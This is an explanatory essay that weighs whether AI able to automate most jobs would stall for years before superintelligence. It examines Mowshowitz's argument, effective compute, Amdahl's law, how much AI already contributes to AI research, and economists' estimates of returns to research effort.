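# Would AI that can automate most jobs stall for years before superintelligence?

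## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide it into stages. Two of these are a stage when AI can do most paid jobs and a later one, superintelligence, when AI is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including research. Serious estimates of the time between these stages range from months to decades. That time matters because it is how long governments, companies and workers would have to get used to AI that roughly matches people before they face AI that far surpasses them.

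In February 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued that a long delay between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence is hard to believe in. His one-paragraph argument appears in "AI #52: Oops", in the section on people who are less worried than others that AI will kill everyone. He was answering a Twitter user named Sully, who had defined AGI as AI that can automate most jobs. Sully had predicted AGI in two or three years and called superintelligence "probably a lot further along". Mowshowitz introduced the post by saying he was still confused that people actually believe superintelligence is much further off than AGI.

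Mowshowitz replied that AI able to automate most jobs would speed up the whole economy, draw investment and competition into AI, and make the labour that goes into building AI cheaper and far more plentiful. "Most jobs" includes most of the things that improve AI, so progress would accelerate just when Sully expected it to slow. A long stall at that point, he argues, would require "a many orders of magnitude difficulty spike" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). He allows that a stall is "not strictly impossible", but writes that he can reach that conclusion only by starting from it and working backwards, and he calls the belief a bizarre kind of wishful thinking.

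Mowshowitz does not number his steps. Written out as premises, they come to this:

1. Most jobs include most of the work that improves AI.
2. AI that can do those jobs brings more money, more competition and cheap research labour into the field.
3. AI research therefore goes much faster.
4. Only a difficulty spike of many orders of magnitude, placed exactly there, could then cause a long stall.
5. Such a spike is improbable.

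None of these premises is obviously false, but some are less secure than others. AI researchers are a tiny part of the labour market, so AI could in principle do "most jobs" and still be unable to do theirs. "Much faster" has no number attached. The word "only" makes the fourth premise a strong claim, since a shortage of chips or a government order to stop might also cause years of delay, and neither is a spike in difficulty. Someone who expects a delay for one of those reasons is not engaging in the wishful thinking that Mowshowitz describes.

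According to the argument, a spike in difficulty just as AI becomes able to automate most jobs would be an unlikely coincidence, because what employers pay people to do has no obvious connection with how hard the next improvement in AI will be. Commenters on the newsletter suggested that there might be a connection, because models that learn by imitating people could be harder to improve beyond human ability.

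### Where the clock starts and stops

Some of the disagreement may be about what words mean. Sully described superintelligence as "some godlike singularity", which is a very high threshold, and Mowshowitz's paragraph gives no threshold. Three terms need definitions.

*Job-automating AI* is AI that can do most of today's paid jobs at least as well and as cheaply as people, whether or not anyone has deployed it. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including research. A *stall* is a period of several years after job-automating AI exists in which progress stops or is too slow to produce superintelligence.

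Other people choose different start and end points, which changes the answer a lot. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives separate odds for several end points.

| After AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, how long until... | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
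| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI in control of labs and factories could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

These are Alexander's subjective odds, and he says that the pace of AI improving itself is one of the biggest blank spots in his model. With the same view of how AI works, he gets a median of four years or ten depending on what he means by superintelligence. The definition above is closer to his geniuses line than to his century-in-a-year line, though it requires a wide margin over the best humans and the geniuses line does not.

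The gap between ability and deployment is even larger. Alexander's median estimate for AI to spread through half of knowledge work is ten years, so he expects that AI will usually surpass the top geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading. If the stall is measured from when AI is actually doing most jobs, there might therefore be no stall, since superintelligence would already exist. The distinction also matters to Mowshowitz's argument. AI companies earn revenue from AI workers only as customers adopt them, but they can use their own models for research as soon as they have them. Slow adoption would therefore reduce the money that the second premise relies on, but not the cheap research labour.

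The argument also depends on which jobs count. Alexander counts knowledge work, the kind people do at a desk. Read literally, "most jobs" also includes the work of cooks, nurses and electricians, and AI would need good robots to replace many of them. If automating office work is enough, the period in question starts earlier, while people still build chip factories and power stations at human speed, so more things could hold progress back. AI that could also do physical work would presumably come later. It could help build the factories, which makes a stall after that point harder to explain.

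A stall also need not be a full stop. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes a period in which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. It forecasts that this period will be messy, will last for years if not decades, and may not end in an explosion. In this forecast AI keeps improving throughout, but slowly, because AI research mixes deep problems with routine ones and because researchers must wait for data and for time on large clusters of chips. That would be a stall in the sense defined above, even though progress never stopped. The essay dates from the days of GPT-4, and its low rating of AI as a software engineer is now out of date, but the point about waiting for hardware does not depend on that rating.

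In the same issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz comments on an exchange between the AI researchers Connor Leahy and Richard Ngo about "takeoff", the usual name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Leahy used a test he credited to Paul Christiano, another researcher: a takeoff is fast unless the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Ngo guessed, with low confidence, that US output would double in 10 to 15 years and then somewhat faster. Mowshowitz replied that "slow" is relative, and that an economy doubling in four years would still be growing very quickly. He also thought that a takeoff that looked slow could become fast with little warning.

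Mowshowitz also leaves the length of a stall open, objecting to "a long period" without giving a figure. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, argues similarly from rising investment and AI's contribution to its own progress, and concludes that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion "take place over years, not centuries". A five-year stall would fit that conclusion. It would also fit Alexander's odds, which give an even chance that the gap between AI that can do most office work and AI that beats the geniuses will last more than four years, and a one in four chance that it will last more than ten. A twenty-year stall with AI doing the research would need a very good explanation, but a two-year stall would need hardly any, since about four years separated OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-4.

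### How AI improves, and what measures it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large panel of experts, names three inputs to progress. Compute is the chips, along with the software and infrastructure around them. Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power into performance. Data is what the model learns from, such as internet text, images and, increasingly, material generated by other models. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold.

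Growth in chips and growth in know-how are hard to compare directly, so researchers convert the second into the first. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing, it is worth as much as a doubling of the chips. This gives a common measure:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the algorithms

The product has no separate term for better data. When cleaner or better-chosen text lets a model reach the same performance with less computing, the efficiency term tends to include the gain.

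*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much effective compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as many. Over the same four years or so, algorithms for pretraining, the main phase of training, improved about threefold a year, or about 80-fold in total. Multiplied together, these gains increased effective compute about 800,000-fold. Including gains from post-training, the further tuning after pretraining, brings the total closer to ten million. The paper puts yearly growth in effective compute from pretraining alone at more than tenfold.

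The chip side of that product is fairly solid, but the algorithm side is not. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) brings together several narrower measurements. One starts from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test. Removing the part due to better hardware leaves a gain of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Another finds that the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition halves every nine months, or falls about two and a half times a year. Raw prices for a fixed capability have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year, but those falls also reflect cheaper chips, companies' pricing decisions, and extra computing spent in training to make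 a model cheaper to run. A gain of about threefold a year seems the best supported figure for the efficiency of algorithms at a fixed task, with a wide margin either way.

A deeper problem is that the two factors may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much each innovation contributed to the gains, and attributes 88% of the total (measured in logarithms) to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word after another, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. The other was the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which trained smaller models on more text with the same amount of computation. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore be a by-product of growing computation, and part of it might stop if the stock of chips stopped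 growing. The evidence is partly extrapolation, so this is not settled, but it bears directly on whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep progress going by thinking harder.

Effective compute also measures only what goes into a model. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate AI that can automate most jobs from superintelligence, and any estimate of how large a difficulty spike would have to be to stall progress for years depends on that number.

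### Good's explosion and Bostrom's ratio

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the feedback at the centre of Mowshowitz's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, so his reasoning about feedback didn't help him predict the date. Mowshowitz starts with AI that only has to match people at most jobs, so he needs an extra premise that Good didn't need, which is that matching people is enough to start the process.

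The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the feedback into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the summary that an online reading group made of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, it reads:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom distinguishes a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries, so a stall of five years would fall within his moderate case. He gives no unit for intelligence, so nobody can calculate anything from the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance as it stands.

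A difficulty spike is a jump in recalcitrance. If AI researchers multiply the effort a hundredfold, recalcitrance must also rise a hundredfold to hold progress to its old pace, and even more to slow it down, which is why Mowshowitz speaks of many orders of magnitude. Recalcitrance could also cancel the hundredfold gain gradually, by rising a little with every improvement.

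## Would AI that can do most jobs also be able to do AI research?

Mowshowitz's first premise, that "most jobs" include most of the work that improves AI, is not true by definition. O\*NET, the catalogue economists use to divide the US economy into occupations and tasks, describes about 1,000 jobs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) found only one that came close to the job of an AI researcher. The premise therefore depends on how much the skills used in other jobs overlap with those of an AI researcher.

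AI that can do most jobs might still lack some rare skill that research needs, and then the cheap research labour that Mowshowitz expects would never arrive. Or AI might automate research well before it can do most jobs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this may well happen. The acceleration would then begin before AI reached the threshold in the argument.

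### What the work consists of

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, wrote its own task list because the official one, from O\*NET, was too vague. For example, one O\*NET task for computer scientists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", describes almost everything they do. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six groups. The right-hand column below adds examples of ordinary jobs with similar work.

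| Part of AI research | What it includes | Similar work elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | Product managers, commissioning editors |
| Design | Research ideas, plans for experiments, engineering specifications | Engineers, architects |
| Build | Code and datasets | Software developers |
| Run | Training and testing models, keeping hardware working, fixing faults | IT operations, plant technicians |
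| Analyse | Making sense of experiments and of how models behave | Auditors, market analysts |
| Communicate | Reporting findings, giving feedback, recording decisions | Most office jobs |

Every part of AI research has a counterpart in some other job. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* sorts O\*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of activity. The kinds that research needs are common, with 1,732 statements under analysis, 1,517 under administration (which includes planning and allocating resources) and 992 under design. Although these are counts of task descriptions rather than workers, they suggest that AI able to do most desk jobs would have practised most of what researchers do.

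The same label can cover work of very different difficulty. A safety inspector compares a factory with a written rule, while a researcher looking at a strange result has to decide whether it is a discovery or a bug with no written rule to follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a ladder that exists in many professions. Beginners carry out tasks that someone else has specified, experienced staff receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people choose which problems deserve attention. Most jobs are below the top of that ladder, so AI could do most jobs while people still chose which problems to work on in every field, including AI research.

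### How much of it AI already does

Figures from inside the AI companies show AI contributing a lot to building and little to making decisions. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count includes only lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because some of Claude's lines go untraced and some of the remaining code is in machine-generated files that no person typed either.

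But code is only one part of the work, and lines of code are a bad measure of productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI also lets people produce a lot of code that has very little value.

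A better measure is how much of the whole research process AI can do. Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of a task while a person directs it closely and combines the pieces. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, redirects it as needed and approves the result.

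Anthropic applied this scale to its own research, using internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completes autonomously under high-level supervision. That is a generous reading of level 4, since a person may still step in to correct the AI's course.

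Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. If a lot of work was just below the line in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it above the line. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

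OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. (An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor.) OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six groups, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

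OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. By OpenAI's own account, then, the main difference between an intern and a researcher is in the "decide" row of the table.

AI already beats skilled people at some research tasks when someone sets the goal and the scoring in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

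In another test, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

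Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons. Progress in research probably depends more on strong choices like these than on avoiding wrong turns.

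### Where agents fail at research

All these figures come from companies that sell AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test, in which agents worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by altering the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

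For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments on graphics processors. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, though the team had to patch one bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the original researchers had started with.

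The agents failed at the work that followed their first ideas. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those didn't work, it concluded that no such signal could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

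Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its credit in just over two of the six days, but most of the other failures recurred.

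Two questions are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which they had spent months on with far more computing power than the agents had. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and it discloses that some of its core members are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely any time soon. But the papers were not borderline cases, and Chan and colleagues report a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging is part of running experiments, so the remaining weakness is not limited to choosing what to study.

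These systems cannot do most jobs either, so none of this refutes the premise by itself. To refute it, one would have to find a skill that research needs and most jobs do not. Several of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe are not specific to research. The agents forgot explicit instructions as the days went by, misjudged how much time they had left, and stuck to plans that were not working. An accountant or an event planner who did these things would soon lose the job. AI that had overcome these faults would be better at jobs in general, including research. Judging what makes a finding worth publishing and creatively redesigning a failed study are closer to being research-specific skills.

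There is less evidence on ordinary paid work, but it shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's Economic Index report, which uses data on how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But Claude can already do large parts of some occupations, such as data entry. Many jobs consist mainly of short tasks, so AI might do a lot of them without ever learning to manage a week-long project.

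An earlier experiment by members of the same team is probably the best single piece of evidence for a gap between ordinary work and research. A similar agent, running an older Claude model, built and shipped an iPhone app on its own. People are paid to do this kind of software work, and AI could do it before it could produce a research paper.

How much this gap matters depends on what kind of work moves AI forward. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two changes account for 88% of measured gains in efficiency, which suggests that rare ideas matter more than Anthropic's argument implies. One change, the transformer, was a new design, but the other, the Chinchilla rebalancing,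 came from measuring many training runs and fitting curves to the results, which is much closer to what agents can already do. Anthropic also allows that more computing and data might never produce research judgement, and that getting past this obstacle might take an idea as large as a replacement for the transformer.

### What if research comes first?

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give several reasons to expect AI companies to automate research before most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and they understand that work better than they understand nursing or law.

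If "most jobs" includes physical ones, AI will probably be able to do AI research first, because it can improve a training method without being able to rewire a house. The order is much less clear if the phrase means only desk jobs. Success is easy to measure when the task is to make code run faster, but not when it is to answer the open-ended questions on which the agents failed. AI may therefore automate the measurable parts of research before most office jobs and the open-ended parts after them.

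The order also matters because Mowshowitz expects a burst of cheap research labour when AI becomes able to do most jobs. If research comes first, that labour is already at work by then, and reaching the threshold adds little. If automated research greatly accelerates further AI research, AI might far surpass the best researchers before it can do most physical jobs, leaving hardly any gap in which to stall. But if that effect is weak, human and AI researchers would have used up the easy gains from automation before AI could do most jobs, and a gap of some years would be more plausible than Mowshowitz suggests.

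### The arithmetic of partial automation

For some time, perhaps a long time, AI will do part of the research and people the rest. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the effect on the overall pace. If AI takes over a share *p* of the working time and does that share *s* times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work. If AI does 90 days of that work instantly, 10 days remain and the project goes ten times as fast. Better AI cannot speed it up further as long as the last 10 days stay at human speed. If AI instead does the 90 days of work at ten times human speed, that part takes 9 days, the whole project takes 19, and the speed-up is 5.3. If AI does only 70 days of the work, but instantly, 30 days remain and the speed-up is 3.3.

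| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Most that is possible, if AI is instantaneous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few per cent of research. Going from 50% to 90% raises the maximum speedup fivefold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another tenfold. Automating a large share of research can therefore speed it up only a little. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up much of the work that it does not lead. It could also be smaller, because people spend time supervising AI, and because nobody outside the company knows how well the index matches hours of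 work. Even a reliable figure for staff output would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress.

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company now also has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. When staff tested the reviewer against past incidents on claude.ai, they found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs responsible. So AI can take over some of the slow work too, but far from all of it.

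The formula assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, but they don't have to. If choosing the best of ten experiments takes a person a week and agents can run all ten in a day, it makes sense to run all ten. This replaces scarce judgement with computing power, so it only works while there are spare chips. Some slow tasks may also become unnecessary. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can pass on information in other ways.

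The slow share can also shrink as models improve, and each time it halves, the ceiling doubles. Chan and colleagues point to an economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. They say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

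For this reason, one of Anthropic's claims seems too strong. The company argues that the evidence still implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement and people keep setting the direction. But if setting the direction takes 5% of the work and stays at 5%, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. The gain would be enormous, but it would level off. It could keep compounding only if the human share kept shrinking, or if each human decision came to direct more useful work.

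It is harder to tell whether AI can take over the judging. Kirgis and colleagues note that an AI reviewer able to tell good research from bad could drive quick progress, because developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. The AI reviewer in their study rejected bad papers, but the agents produced only bad papers, so it may reject everything. Good examples of research judgement to train on may also be scarce.

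Tasks that still take as long as they do now limit how much AI can speed up research, but on their own they can't make it slower than it was without AI. They could still cause a stall if superintelligence was a long way off to begin with. Suppose human researchers would have needed 20 years to get from job-automating AI to superintelligence. If AI does 90% of their work instantly, getting there still takes at least two years, and if it does 70%, at least six.

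## How much faster would AI research go, and would the gain grow or fade?

When AI takes over AI research from people, the pace of progress jumps. The new pace could then keep rising, hold steady or fall back towards the old one. Mowshowitz's third premise, that research goes much faster, requires only the initial jump. But his conclusion that a long stall is improbable also depends on the faster pace lasting until superintelligence arrives.

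### How large the AI workforce would be

A company with a model that can do a researcher's job could run many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the amount of text a company's chips can produce in a day by the amount that a day of research requires. OpenAI's chips alone can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is often a short word or part of a longer one). On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about tenfold either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

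This number assumes that the company uses all its chips for research and none for paying customers. If it gave a tenth of its capacity to research, it would still have 2 million AI researchers at the central estimate. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. If a day's work took a hundred times as many tokens, the company's full capacity could still run 200,000 AI researchers, far more than any AI company employs.

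The AI workforce would also grow without any new chips. Whenever better software halves the computing a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year. If better software caused all of that fall, the number of AI researchers would grow a hundredfold in eight months to a little over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Cheaper chips explain part of the fall in prices, so the hundredfold growth would take longer, but probably far less than decades.

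### Why the pace would rise by much less

A thousand times as many researchers would make research less than a thousand times as fast. Some would try the same ideas, some would have to wait for other people's results, and all would spend time keeping up with the others' findings. To account for these losses, economists assume that the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make research about 126 times as fast. At 0.5 the gain is about 32 times, and at 0.3 it is about 8 times.

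The losses could be worse for AI than for people. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that directing 10,000 AI workers in a data centre at one problem would be nearly impossible. Similar models tend to think of similar solutions, so extra copies soon add very little. Supervision is also a limit. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert therefore expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take to determine how fast research goes.

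Lambert holds almost exactly the view that Mowshowitz calls bizarre. He accepts that models might soon be able to replace most remote workers, but still expects a few years of what he calls lossy self-improvement. During those years, models would be central to building AI, but progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

I find supervision the weaker of Lambert's two points, because it describes people directing agents, and AI that could do most jobs could presumably do a manager's job too. Lambert says the models will run into the same problem too, but he doesn't explain why managers that a company can copy would run out of tasks as soon as people do. His point about the similarity of the copies is harder to answer. Past estimates of λ come from human researchers, who differ from one another much more than copies of a model do, so λ may well be lower for AI.

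Even a low λ could overstate the speedup from an enormous workforce, because the formula makes research arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In July 2026 the economist Philip Trammell argued that research can't be divided up without limit. If the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, a million researchers can't run both at once. The usual test of whether AI progress will explode compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. As Epoch AI explains, Trammell's limit adds another parameter to that test. AI research could therefore pass the usual test on its past record and still take longer to explode than the test implies. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, and that an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

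None of this shows that the first speed-up would be small. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or that their researchers worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so it would be surprising if adding millions of good researchers made hardly any difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because each extra researcher usually adds less as the total grows. Nobody has a reliable figure for the first speed-up.

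### The growth equation

To work out whether the gain would grow or fade, researchers use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for the losses from working in parallel, and the exponent φ (phi) captures how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better, because the team has already found the easy ideas.

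While people do the research, *L* grows only when companies hire. With AI researchers, *L* grows whenever the software improves, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. That makes *L* proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(φ + λ)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

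growth rate = c · A^(φ + λ − 1)

This rises with *A* if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that λ is greater than 1 − φ. The ratio of those two numbers is called the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

If *r* is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant pace. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

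Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain *r* without the equation. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Research is measured by the labour that goes into it, so 200 people working for a year count twice as much as 100. The paper's example of *r* above 1 is the human population. It was about 200 million two thousand years ago and took 1,100 years to double, but the doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took only 40 years. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it.

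### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing two growth rates over the same period. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months while the number of researchers doubles every nine months. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, so *r* is 1.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects measurements of the first rate. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Rougher measurements over shorter periods suggest that efficiency doubled every four to six months for language translation and every four months for the game of Go. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months. The cost of running them halved about every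 3.6 months, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that drop. Eth and Davidson use a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency. They measure research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1.

Less encouragingly, they also report that close to half of algorithms of all kinds, including those unrelated to AI, had basically no efficiency gains over several decades.

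The table adds figures that Davidson and colleagues compiled, including an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden for AI software as a whole. It also includes results from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), as Chan and colleagues report them. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each of three AI subfields.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
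| --- | --- | --- |
| Training image-recognition models | 1.4 | |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | |
| Three subfields of AI (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| AI software as a whole (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI software, allowing for scarce computing (Eth and Davidson) | | 0.5 to 2 |

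Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges are very wide. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fade. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. Their odds rise to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

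In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a simple calculation that depends heavily on weak data. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year and that research effort, including computing, also grows threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1, exactly on the threshold. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, the lowest estimate would give a return of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

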